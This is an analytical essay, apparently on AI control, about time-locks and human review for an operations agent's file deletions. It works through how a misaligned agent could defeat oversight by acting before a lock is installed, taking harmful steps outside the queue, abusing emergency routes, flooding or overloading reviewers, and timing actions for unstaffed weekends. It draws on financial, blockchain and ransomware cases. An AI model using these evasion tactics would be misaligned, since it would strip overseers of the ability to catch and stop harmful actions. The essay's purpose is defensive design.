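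In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7%. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached the first threshold at 13:12 and the second at 13:33, minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58, with only about a minute of trading between the two halts. The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January.

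In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues studied those four days minute by minute. They found sudden price jumps in 1.60% of minutes, compared with 0.48% in the ten trading days before the rule began. The jumps became more likely as the index approached the 5% threshold. But the index was no more likely to fall in the next minute when it was close to the threshold, and ordinary volatility did not accelerate. The result therefore depends on rare jumps, and the main contract had only ten of them while the rule was in force.

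A separate analysis found no magnet effect between the two Chinese thresholds. On days when the index had moved 5%, it did not tend to continue to 7%. But the data came from 2015, before China had a market-wide circuit breaker, so the analysis can't show how traders behave when they expect a halt.

European data fit the theory less well. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two large trading venues and found no magnet effect. Trading slowed as an interruption approached. This may be because investors don't much mind a brief pause, whereas a company that loses access to its cash for ten business days could be unable to pay its staff. If so, longer delays give stronger reasons to act early, and a 24-hour delay is long for an agent that can delete a folder in seconds.

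Unlike gates and circuit breakers, the company's lock applies to every deletion from the day it starts, so once it is running the agent has no approaching threshold to beat. The agent can still act before the company introduces or lengthens the lock, and it may find actions that the lock does not cover.

### Actions that never enter the queue

The lock in the example delays deletions, but an agent could make files unrecoverable in other ways, such as overwriting them or shortening the time the company keeps its backups. If those actions run immediately, the damage may be complete before reviewers see anything. The lock would still appear to work, because every deletion in the queue would wait the full 24 hours.

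Preparatory steps are easy to overlook because they do little harm by themselves. For example, a change to the backups can make a deletion irreversible. A reviewer who approves the deletion because a backup exists may be relying on outdated information. Checking the backup again just before the deletion runs would catch this, provided the agent cannot alter the result of the check.

Incomplete coverage matters much more when the agent is misaligned. Suppose the lock covers 95% of harmful actions and stops 90% of those it covers. If an agent causes harm only through random mistakes, 5% of its harmful actions never enter the queue and another 9.5% get through it, so the lock stops 85.5%. A misaligned agent that knows the rules can choose from the uncovered 5% every time, and the lock then stops nothing. A company that tests its lock only with random mistakes would badly overestimate its protection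 against such an agent.

Some actions have to stay outside the queue because the agent could not work otherwise. Limiting their size can still contain the damage, as the cap on the ENS working group's withdrawals does. The company could similarly let its agent delete a small amount of temporary data immediately and make any deletion beyond that amount wait. The limit has to apply to the total deleted over a period, because the agent could otherwise split one large deletion into many small ones.

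### Emergency routes

People who run a delay usually also need a faster route for emergencies. In *Legitimate Overrides*, an analysis of 705 incidents at blockchain projects, small groups with the power to intervene typically contained the harm in about 30 minutes, while a vote of token holders took days. The small groups also protected 2.5 times as much money as the votes did. Speed may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods may have been used for different kinds of incident. Still, a project that had to wait several days to stop a theft would probably lose most of its money.

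A harmful action can also take the fast route. In April 2022, Beanstalk, an Ethereum project that issued a currency meant to hold a steady value, had two ways to carry out a proposal. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* describes an ordinary route that required a full voting period and a faster one for emergencies. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the emergency route required a wait of only 24 hours and a majority of about two-thirds.

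On 17 April, an attacker used borrowed voting power to pass a malicious proposal through the emergency route. The ordinary voting period offered no protection because this route bypassed it. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft of users' assets at about $77 million. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, estimates the total damage at about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million.

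The attacker waited the required 24 hours before gathering a majority. Anyone who looked at the proposal during the wait would have seen that it did not yet have enough votes to pass. Once it had the votes, it could run immediately, so nobody had time to react. The 24-hour delay would have been more useful after the vote. Similarly, if the delay on an AI agent's emergency request ends before somebody declares the emergency, reviewers have no time to question the declaration.

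Beanstalk's software had carried out successful proposals automatically. After the theft, the project gave that job to a group of nine people, five of whom must agree. Beanstalk Farms (2022) said the group would also check that each proposal matched its description. Beanstalk's later rules kept a fast route. An ordinary vote lasts seven days, but the group can carry out a proposal after 24 hours if more than two-thirds of all votes support it. The group can also make an urgent repair or pause the system without a vote, though it must tell the public. The redesign makes it harder for borrowed votes to decide the outcome, but users now have to trust the nine people.

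A group of people is not a sufficient safeguard if it can act instantly and outsiders can take over its powers. Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had a security council that could approve administrative changes with two of its five signatures. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, reports that these changes took effect with no time-lock. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (Garcia, 2026) reports that an attacker took over the council's powers on 1 April 2026 and that Drift lost about $280 million. The ENS security council is safer in this respect because it has only the power to cancel, so attackers who captured it could obstruct the DAO but not take its money.

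### Closing the early routes

The simplest protection against an agent acting before review begins is to install the lock before giving it dangerous access. If the lock in the first example also stopped 90% of hurried actions, their chance of success would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. The agent's best option would then be to prepare, which would succeed with probability 0.08. However, the company would have to choose what to lock before seeing the agent at work, so it would probably lock some harmless actions and make the agent less useful in its first weeks.

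For an agent that already has access, the company can withdraw the permission to delete, install the lock and then restore the permission. It should do this without warning, because an agent that expects to lose the permission has the same reason to hurry. The clean-up then stops until the permission is restored, with no notice to colleagues who depend on it. Lengthening an existing lock creates a similar problem if the new delay does not apply to actions already in the queue, as in OpenZeppelin's Sui version, because a proposer who hears of the change can schedule actions under the old rule. Applying the longer delay to the whole queue would prevent this, but some legitimate actions would miss their deadlines.

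It also helps to avoid triggers that the agent can predict. A constant delay has no trigger once it is running, but it makes every routine deletion wait. If the lock instead became longer after the agent had deleted 100 files in a day, a misaligned agent would have a reason to make its harmful deletion one of the first 100. The company could keep this threshold secret, but then an honest agent couldn't plan its work as easily, and a misaligned one might discover the threshold by watching when its delays changed.

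A better trigger could also help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a theoretical model that a trading halt based on volatility causes less of a magnet effect than one based on price. Chen similarly told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct signs that a market has stopped working, and that a threshold set too close to normal movements can backfire. For the operations agent, signs of trouble might include changes to backups or requests for folders unrelated to its task. These are harder to define than a number of files, so reviewers would get more false alarms.

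The emergency route should have fewer powers than the ordinary one. It can quickly pause the agent, cancel an action or withdraw a permission, since these steps usually leave the files intact. An urgent deletion should follow default-hold and wait for a person on call. The agent should have no say in whether an emergency exists, because it may be able to create the conditions for one, such as a nearly full disk. The company would have to pay somebody to be available at night, and if that person didn't answer, a real emergency could get worse while the deletion waited.

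Extending the lock to preparatory steps takes up reviewers' time. If the agent proposes 40 deletions a day, the company's two reviewers can easily keep up, since they can check 96 actions. If each deletion also involves two preparatory steps that must wait for review, the queue grows to 120 actions a day, and the reviewers fall behind even when the agent is honest. They could review each deletion and its preparation together as one plan, but a plan takes longer to check than a single action. It is probably better to lock only the steps that change backups, permissions or the lock itself, and to accept that some less obvious preparation will go unreviewed.

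## Submitting more than reviewers can check

A longer list of actions to review can overwhelm the company's two reviewers even when the agent is honest. A misaligned agent could overwhelm them on purpose by proposing one harmful deletion among hundreds of harmless ones.

### How many actions reviewers can check

Suppose reviewers can properly check m actions an hour and the review window contains H staffed hours. They can check at most mH actions before the window closes. If N actions are pending, where N is greater than mH, and the reviewers have no useful way to pick out the risky ones, they check any given harmful action with probability mH/N. For the company, m is 12 and H is eight, so reviewers can check at most 96 actions. If the agent submits 480 actions at once, they check the harmful one with probability 0.2.

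The table assumes, as before, that reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful actions they check.

| Actions pending | Share checked in the window | Chance that a harmful action runs under default-execute | Time to clear the queue under default-hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 100% | 20% | 8 staffed hours |
| 192 | 50% | 60% | 16 staffed hours |
| 480 | 20% | 84% | 40 staffed hours |
| 960 | 10% | 92% | 80 staffed hours |

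The agent gets most of the benefit from a moderate flood of proposals. Doubling the number of pending actions from 96 to 192 adds 40 percentage points to the harmful action's chance of running, while doubling it from 480 to 960 adds only eight. Reviewers could mistake 192 deletions for a busy day's work.

Under default-hold, 480 proposals create a backlog of 40 staffed hours, a full working week, but no unchecked action runs. When a reviewer reaches the harmful deletion, it has the same 20% chance of approval as it would have had without the flood. However, the backlog delays legitimate work. If the agent also proposes 40 legitimate deletions a day, the reviewers have only 56 checks a day left for the backlog and need almost nine working days to clear it. Colleagues will complain long before then, and a manager may tell the reviewers to hurry, which would undo much of the protection.

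The figure of 0.2 also depends on reviewers checking actions in an order unrelated to which one is harmful. If they always start with the oldest proposal, they never get beyond the 96th, and an agent that knows this can submit the harmful action after that point. Checking in random order removes this advantage without adding work for the reviewers.

The company's response to finding a harmful action also matters. Suppose the agent hides five harmful deletions among the 480. Reviewers have only a 16% chance of checking and recognising any particular one, but about a 58% chance of catching at least one. If the company responds to a catch by cancelling everything the agent has pending, it stops all five. If it cancels only the deletions that reviewers recognise, it stops fewer than one of the five on average, counting the cases where reviewers catch none.

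### Flooding on the Lightning Network

The Lightning Network, a payment system built on top of Bitcoin, faces the same limit. Two users open a channel by locking up bitcoin, and they can pay each other without recording every payment on the blockchain. Each pending payment has a time-lock. If one side stops cooperating, the other has to claim its money on the blockchain before the lock expires, or it may lose the money. Like the company's reviewers, the user must respond in time, and only so many responses fit in each block of transactions.

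According to Bitcoin Optech's *Expiration floods*, closing a channel with the maximum number of pending payments takes up so much space that only about 10 such closures fit in a block. If the locks expire in 10 blocks, about 100 closures fill all the available space, and beyond that some users can't claim their money in time. If the locks last 100 blocks, it takes about 1,000 closures. The formula is the same as for reviewers, with 10 closures per block in place of m and the number of blocks in place of H.

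Harris and Zohar (2020), in *Flood & Loot*, calculated that 85 channels are enough to guarantee that somebody loses money, even if users' claims fill every block. They then simulated a flood of 100 channels on a private test network, and 7,402 of 48,300 payments (15%) missed their deadline, as the formula predicts if there is room for 85 channels out of 100. On the real network, claims compete for space with everybody else's transactions, so fewer than 85 channels may be enough. The company's 96 checks a day is similarly a best case, because its reviewers also have other things to do.

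Much of the time the locks allowed went unused. LND, the most popular Lightning software, gave users 40 blocks to respond by default but started closing a channel only 10 blocks before the deadline. Harris and Zohar recommended starting earlier, especially when many payments are pending, although this would sometimes close a channel with an honest partner who was slow to answer. Reviewers similarly lose capacity when they leave the queue until late in the day.

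A flood can also happen by accident. Bitcoin Optech notes that a software bug could make many users close their channels at once, and some would lose money even though everybody had followed the rules.

Longer locks protect Lightning users better than a longer review window would protect the company. An attacker who wants to flood the network needs ten times as many channels to defeat a lock ten times as long, and each channel needs money and a willing partner. An AI agent can write ten times as many proposals with almost no extra effort. If the company doubled the staffed hours in its review window, reviewers could check 192 of the 480 actions, but the agent could cancel out the improvement by submitting 960.

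### When each request takes longer to check

The reviewers' real limit is their combined time of 960 minutes a day, which is enough to check 96 actions at ten minutes each. If the agent submits only 96 actions but makes each one complicated enough to take 50 minutes, the reviewers can check 19 of them, or about 20%. That is the same share as when the agent submitted 480 actions, and a limit of 96 actions a day would not have prevented it.

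Governments already receive both kinds of flood. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other reputable sources blamed AI for a surge in demand on a public service. Requests became more numerous in 60% of the cases, more complex in 90%, and both in 50%. Some letters to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long.

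Most of the people behind these requests acted in good faith, and Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the surges. Their figures may also overstate the share of complex requests, because an official can recognise a long AI-written letter but may not notice that AI filled in a short form. Still, the cases show that it now takes little effort to produce something that a person needs hours to read.

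Limits on the number of items submitted can even encourage more complex submissions. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that after the European Patent Office introduced extra fees in 2008 for applications with many claims (the numbered statements of what a patent protects), applicants made fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. The descriptions in patent applications have been getting longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but charge little for length.

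For an operations agent, a complex request might be a short script that deletes files according to several conditions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of AI agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 31 of them, part of the problem was an approval request that gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command but not the files the command would affect. The company could refuse scripts and accept only plain lists of files from a single folder. Each check would then be quicker, but the agent would have to split honest work into more requests.

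### How reviewers respond to a growing queue

In the model so far, reviewers check 96 actions properly and leave the rest unchecked. In practice they may skim all 480, which would look better in the records and could be just as dangerous.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

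The extra work thus went almost entirely into silent approvals, as one would expect if reviewers have a fixed amount of careful attention. But code quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did follow-up fixes, though He and colleagues point out that these measures miss some defects. The code also came from coworkers and tools that were trying to do the job well, so a lenient review usually had nothing harmful to miss. A misaligned agent would most want reviewers to skim the few changes that matter.

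*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by roughly half since early 2024, which suggests that reviewers are paying less attention. The rate also fell for code that showed no sign of AI use. The data covered between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests a quarter.

Reviewers may also relax as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. When the reviews were divided into ten stages of experience, it rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last. Comments per review fell by 22%. The effect was modest compared with the variation between reviewers, 52% of whom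 became more approving and 28% less so.

Better code from the agents could also explain the rise in approvals, and Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no direct measure of quality. Two of their findings make it less likely to be the full explanation. Approval rates followed a reviewer's own experience more closely than the date, whereas better code should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. The reviewers who became much more approving also wrote fewer comments, while those whose approval rate hardly changed commented about as much as before. The time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because proposals spent longer in a queue.

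*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers used Anthropic's coding agent and had to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, used this comparison to justify making automated checks the default.

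The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk, so professional reviewers guarding their company's data would probably do better. Still, a recognition rate of 80% looks optimistic for people who approve requests all day. The decline matters most under default-hold. If the recognition rate fell to 5%, reviewers who worked through the whole backlog would approve the harmful deletion 95% of the time. So default-hold protects against flooding only while the company tolerates the backlog and reviewers keep taking their ten minutes.

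Sending more actions to reviewers can make a system less safe if the reviewers' attention runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 agent actions. A program scored the risk of each action, sent the riskier ones to a simulated human reviewer and let the others run. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of checks, called its capacity, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further check, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 checks, 42% of dangerous actions got through when the program sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer, and 57% got through when it sent everything. Across the three capacities tested, safety peaked when the reviewer saw between 64% and 72% of the actions.

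Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the peak follows directly from that assumption. The performance of Anthropic's testers also declined, but it started at 17%, not 100%, so their results don't show where the best point would be for real reviewers. The simulation is more useful as a warning about sending routine actions to the reviewer. When the program sent 88% of them, 50 harmless actions gave a malicious one a 40% chance of getting through. When it sent only 26%, the reviewer caught the malicious action until there were about 100 harmless ones.

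### Limits on pending actions

The company could limit how many actions each agent may have pending. With four agents, a limit of 24 each would keep the total within the 96 that reviewers can check. Once an agent reached its limit, the lock would reject new actions until one of the pending ones ran or a reviewer cancelled one. The limit would also slow honest work, and a legitimate clean-up of 400 deletions would take more than two weeks.

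Each agent needs its own limit, because if all four shared an allowance of 96, one could use it up and stop the others from working. Lightning has a similar problem. LND allowed 483 pending payments per channel by default, while two other popular programs allowed 30. With the lower limit, a flood needs about 16 times as many channels to create the same number of payments. But Harris and Zohar warn that a lower limit also makes it easier to block a channel by filling it with payments that never complete.

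The limit must also apply to all copies of an agent combined, because five copies with 24 pending actions each could exceed what the reviewers can check. Naito similarly notes that people can evade a limit on submissions by opening more accounts unless somebody verifies their identity. As long as no agent has permission to create accounts, a company can solve this more easily than a patent office because it issues its agents' accounts itself.

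Such limits still seem rare. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found in *Approve What, Exactly?* that none of the seven agent systems they could measure limited floods of approval requests within a run. Their own design does, but it only partly withstood flooding in tests with a simulated human reviewer.

A command that cancels all of an agent's pending actions at once is easy to add. If an agent that normally proposes 40 deletions a day suddenly proposed 480, a reviewer would easily notice, and could clear the queue in seconds and then ask why it grew. Any legitimate actions in the queue would have to start again, so reviewers need to know that nobody will blame them for a false alarm. The command is less useful if the volume grows slowly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled for ordinary reasons, and a reviewer there would have had no obvious moment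 to object.

### Choosing what to check

With useful triage, which ranks actions by risk, reviewers no longer have to divide their attention equally among the harmful deletion and the 479 other actions. Suppose a classifier flags 89% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did with the dangerous commands, and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones. It would flag about 73 of the 480 actions, and the reviewers could check them all. The harmful deletion would then run 29% of the time under default-execute, compared with 84% without triage. The agent would have to propose more than 640 actions for the flagged ones to exceed the reviewers' capacity.

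However, a misaligned agent may be able to choose a harmful action that the classifier classes as routine. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with attacks built to find its weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. An agent that can try many variations may find the remaining gaps, so reviewers should also check some actions that the classifier has not flagged. In the example, they would have time to check 23 of these, which gives them about a 6% chance of checking a harmful one that the classifier missed. That chance is low, but the agent could no longer be sure that an unflagged action would go unchecked.

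Triage also doesn't seem to eliminate overload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of people who review code, found no evidence that AI review tools remove the difficulty of reviewing a growing volume of code. Its interviews suggest that teams may adopt the tools because they are already overloaded, so the survey can't show how those teams would have coped without the tools.

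### Reviewing related actions together

Reviewers could check the 480 deletions as 24 groups of 20. If a group took 30 minutes, the two reviewers would need 720 of their 960 minutes and could finish in a day. If it took 50 minutes, they would get through 80% of the groups. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that similarly keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed them all together. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer decisions from the user, and the agents succeeded as often as before. The system can't undo an agent's access to information such as a password, so it asks the user before allowing sensitive access.

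People may also review a plan more carefully than a single command. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Users probably rejected some of those plans because they were unhelpful, so the gap doesn't measure how well users spot danger.

Grouping also helps when no single step looks harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden requests. Approval fell to 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the request, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a plain log of the earlier steps. It was lowest, at 24.2%, when the prompt presented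 the same facts but linked the request to the steps that explained its effect. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving reviewers more information, and the study was too small to show that the linked version was better than the log.

But the median decision took 33.2 seconds with the linked history and 16.3 with the ordinary prompt, so reviewers using the history could make only about half as many checks per hour. At these rates, under default-execute, quick checks would stop about a fifth more harmful actions per hour than careful ones if the queue was too long to finish. Careful checks would stop more if reviewers had time to check at least 60% of the queue carefully. Under default-hold, careful checks are safer however long the queue is, because harmful actions run only if a reviewer approves them.

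The agent should not decide which actions belong together, or it could put the harmful deletion in the middle of a long, boring group. The lock could instead group actions by folder or task and limit the size of each group. Even then, reviewers would miss some connections. Hossain and colleagues found that when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with the linked history and 7 of 30 with the plain log.

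### Testing the reviewers

The company can test whether its reviewers are still paying attention by adding harmful-looking actions that it made itself and that can't run. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest treating missed test cases as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. The test cases measure the recognition rate directly, whereas the number of completed reviews shows only how quickly people are working.

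Five test cases a day would use about 5% of the company's reviewer capacity. One day's results would mean little, because reviewers who recognise 80% of harmful actions would still miss at least three of the five on about 6% of days, but results over several weeks would be more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to judge people's performance. Reviewers who know this might learn to recognise the test cases and pay less attention to everything else. The test cases therefore need to resemble real proposals and change often, and somebody has to spend time writing them.

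### A cap on reviewers' workload

Naito proposes that an institution cap total review time in each period at K minutes, which would work against both large numbers of submissions and complex ones. Reviewers take submissions in order, give each one the time it needs, and carry over whatever they haven't finished. If a period starts with a backlog of Q minutes and new submissions need A minutes of review, the next period starts with a backlog of Q + A − K minutes, or zero if that is negative.

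Naito proves that review time then never exceeds K, however many submissions arrive and however complex they are. If a submission takes longer than expected, reviewers finish fewer that day instead of rushing, so the quality of each check should not fall. Naito cites some evidence that having less time makes checks worse, from research on patent examiners whose promotions came with fewer hours per application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid.

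The cap does not limit the backlog. If the company sets K at 960 minutes a day and its agents submit work that needs 1,200, the backlog grows by 240 minutes a day and reaches a full week of review after 20 working days. The backlog stays bounded only if the company also restricts submissions, so that over any period new work exceeds review capacity by no more than a fixed total. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years.

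The guarantee is a mathematical result about workload, and Naito has not tested the proposal in a real institution. The guarantee also assumes that unfinished work waits. Under default-execute, an action that reviewers carry over to the next day may already have run, so a cap on their hours would keep each check careful but leave most of the proposals unchecked. The lock would have to refuse proposals beyond the cap, or at least not start their 24 hours until reviewers had time for them. Alternatively, it could pause the clock when the queue is too long.

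The company could combine the cap with the limit for each agent by giving each of the four agents 240 reviewer minutes a day. An agent could use them on 24 simple deletions or a few complicated ones, and it would gain nothing by making its requests harder to read. The lock would have to estimate how long each review would take, perhaps from the number of files and folders, and correct the allowance afterwards. An honest agent with a difficult task would sometimes run out of minutes by mid-morning, and somebody would have to decide whether to let it use another agent's share. The allowance would also have to follow the reviewers' timetable, because nobody reviews requests on Saturdays.

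## Waiting until few people are watching

The company's 24-hour lock keeps running on Saturdays, when neither reviewer is at work. An agent that times a harmful deletion well can therefore have it run before anybody opens the queue, without needing to hide it among hundreds of others.

### Counting the staffed hours

A deletion that enters the queue on Tuesday at 10:00 gets the usual eight staffed hours before it can run the next morning. A deletion that enters on Friday at 17:00 can run on Saturday at 17:00, with no staffed hours in between. The company would need a 72-hour delay, three times as long, to give the Friday deletion eight staffed hours, because the delay would then last until Monday at 17:00.

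| Length of lock | Staffed hours from Tuesday 10:00 | From Friday 17:00 | From Friday 17:00, if Monday is a holiday | Starting times with no staffed hours in a normal week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 7 | 0 | 0 | 52% |
| 24 hours | 8 | 0 | 0 | 24% |
| 72 hours | 24 | 8 | 0 | None |
| 168 hours | 40 | 40 | 32 | None |

The longest unstaffed gap in a normal week lasts 64 hours, from Friday at 17:00 to Monday at 9:00, and any shorter lock can fit inside it. A lock of exactly one week contains 40 staffed hours whenever it starts, but few companies could wait a week for every routine deletion.

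More generally, let a(t) be the number of reviewers at work at time t. An action that enters a lock of length L at time s receives total attention A(s), the sum of a(t) from s to s + L. A patient misaligned agent picks the s that minimizes A(s). A midweek deletion gets eight staffed hours whatever time it enters the 24-hour lock, so the agent gains nothing by waiting for night and has to wait for the weekend.

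Averaged over all starting times, the 24-hour window contains 5.7 staffed hours. The company would measure roughly that figure if its agent proposed deletions around the clock without regard to the timetable. But a misaligned agent could choose a starting time that leaves no staffed hours in the window, so the delay should be judged by that minimum.

An agent also needs fewer actions to flood the reviewers when the delay window is only partly staffed. If a harmful deletion enters on Friday at 16:00, its window includes one staffed hour, in which the reviewers can check 12 actions. With 60 actions pending, they would check the deletion with probability 0.2, the same as with 480 pending in midweek.

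### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Thieves have planned around closed offices on a much larger scale. In *The Lazarus heist*, White and Lee describe how hackers tried to empty the account that Bangladesh's central bank holds at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The FBI attributes the attack to North Korea. On Thursday 4 February 2016, at 20:36 in Dhaka, the hackers began sending 35 payment orders worth $951 million. It was still morning in New York, so staff there could process the orders while it was night in Dhaka. Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh, and by the time the Bangladeshi bank discovered the theft on Saturday, the weekend had begun in New York too. Much of the money was bound for Manila, where Monday was a public holiday for the Lunar New Year. White and Lee calculate that the hackers had five clear days to move the money.

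The New York Fed had sent two queries about doubtful payments on the Thursday. According to Financial Advisor's *New York Fed Had Major Lapse in Theft, Bangladesh Says*, the bank in Dhaka had few staff over its weekend and took two days to detect the fraud, partly because the hackers had caused a printer fault. When its officials called the New York Fed on Saturday, they couldn't reach anyone.

Dhaka is 11 hours ahead of New York in winter, so normal office hours in the two cities never overlap. The company could have a smaller version of this problem if its reviewers need an administrator's help to cancel a deletion. Only the hours when both a reviewer and an administrator are at work would then count as staffed.

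The timing of the theft doesn't explain the whole loss. Toh (2016), in *Bangladesh Officials Head to Manila to Seek Recovery of Bank Heist Money*, reports that the bank in Manila received warnings from 9:15 on Tuesday, when it reopened. The branch paid out $58.15 million between 10:24 and 11:35, and the bank's settlements department first emailed it at 10:59. One former senator said that only $15.2 million of this left before 11:19. By that account, about $43 million left more than two hours after the first warning, while staff were at work.

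An automatic check prevented most of the losses. The Manila branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also the name of an Iranian ship under sanctions, so the Federal Reserve's software flagged the payments for review. Staff then stopped all but five of the orders. Those five were worth $101 million, but $20 million was returned after a bank employee noticed a spelling mistake in one of them. The thieves kept control of the other $81 million. The check caught the payments by luck, since it was screening for sanctions rather than theft, but it didn't depend on anyone being awake in Dhaka.

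### When ransomware starts

Ransomware attacks, in which attackers encrypt a victim's files so that they can demand payment, give better evidence of how common such timing is than a single theft does. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on 661 cases that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers launched 88% of the ransomware in those cases outside the victim's business hours.

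Sophos counts 8:00 to 18:00 from Monday to Friday as normal working hours, so 70% of the week lies outside them. The figure would therefore be about 70% if attackers struck at random times. Per hour, ransomware was roughly three times as likely to start outside working hours as during them. Over a longer period going back to 2023, 37% of attacks of all kinds began between 23:00 and 3:00, which is a sixth of the day.

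Sophos found that ransomware attacks were spread almost evenly over the days of the week, but in Russia, the security company Bi.Zone found that 37% of encryptions happened on Sundays, according to CNews' *Bi.Zone* (2026). More than 18% fell on the 15 weekday public holidays of 2025, which made up 4% of the year. Semperis' *2025 Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) falls between the two, with 52% of attacks on a weekend or holiday, though these make up a little under a third of all days. IAPP's *Thought for the week* adds that 78% of the organisations in the Semperis survey cut their security staff by at least half at those times.

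All three companies sell security services, and none of the samples is random. Some attackers may also be working a normal day several time zones away, though that wouldn't explain the attacks on Sundays and public holidays. An attacker who needs only a few unwatched hours can use any night, which may be why Sophos sees no weekend peak. If the harmful action took 24 hours to go through, the same attacker would have to wait for the weekend.

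### A weekend vote at Compound

It is harder to say whether anybody exploited the weekend at Compound, a lending protocol whose token holders vote on how to use its money. In July 2024 they voted on a proposal to place 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, in an investment scheme for a year. The Golden Boys, a group led by a large token holder known as Humpy, ran the scheme. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports that voting opened late on Thursday 25 July and closed on Sunday 28 July. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

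The group had already lost two votes on similar requests. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, called the third attempt a governance attack. According to Protos' *Compound DAO asleep at the wheel as $25M governance ‘attack’ passes*, he suspected the group of timing it so most of the voting fell on a weekend, when few people would take part. Humpy replied that the arrangement didn't let anyone steal or divert the money, though the trading firm Wintermute had objected that only the group's own signatories could order a withdrawal. One of the signatories hadn't known about the vote but guessed that the plan was meant to make money for everyone, including the group.

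The turnout doesn't fit Lewellen's suspicion very well. About 1.3 million votes were cast that weekend, compared with an average of 508,000 in the first half of 2024, according to a report on Goverland, a platform for DAO governance. Decentralised.co's *Humpty Dumpty Took Over a DAO* gives 710,000 votes against the first attempt and 578,600 against the second, and opposition to the third, held that weekend, fell between the two. The main change was in votes in favour, which rose from 118,500 at the second attempt to 682,191 at the third. Still, the 710,000 votes against the first attempt would have been enough to defeat the third, so a few absences could have decided the result.

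alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues, in *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, suspect that the second attempt was a test of how many votes the opponents could gather. They also note that a successful proposal had to wait two more days in a time-lock. Because the vote closed on a Sunday, this wait included working days. The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* describes how the two sides settled the conflict, and Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) lists the proposal as cancelled. If voting had closed on a Friday evening, the two days could have run out before Monday.

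Buying votes and choosing a convenient date were both within the rules, so whether this was an attack depends on whether actions the rules allow can count as one. Designers of a lock don't have to settle that question, because honest and hostile proposers can both take advantage of a weekend when few people are watching.

### How behaviour follows the expected check

In these cases, the offices' closing times were known in advance. Inspections of US nursing homes are less predictable, since they come unannounced about once a year. But 74% come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one, so staff at a home inspected last month can be fairly sure that the next inspection is far off.

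Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, examined how the homes use this knowledge. They built a weekly index of effort from daily payroll records and from how often homes restrained patients or gave them antipsychotic drugs. They compared each home with itself at different points between inspections, adjusting for changes that affected all homes in the same week. After an inspection, the chance of another was close to zero at first and rose sharply after about 35 weeks. Effort was somewhat high for the first 20 weeks, when inspectors may return to check whether the home has fixed its problems. It was lowest in the middle of the cycle and rose again as the next inspection approached.

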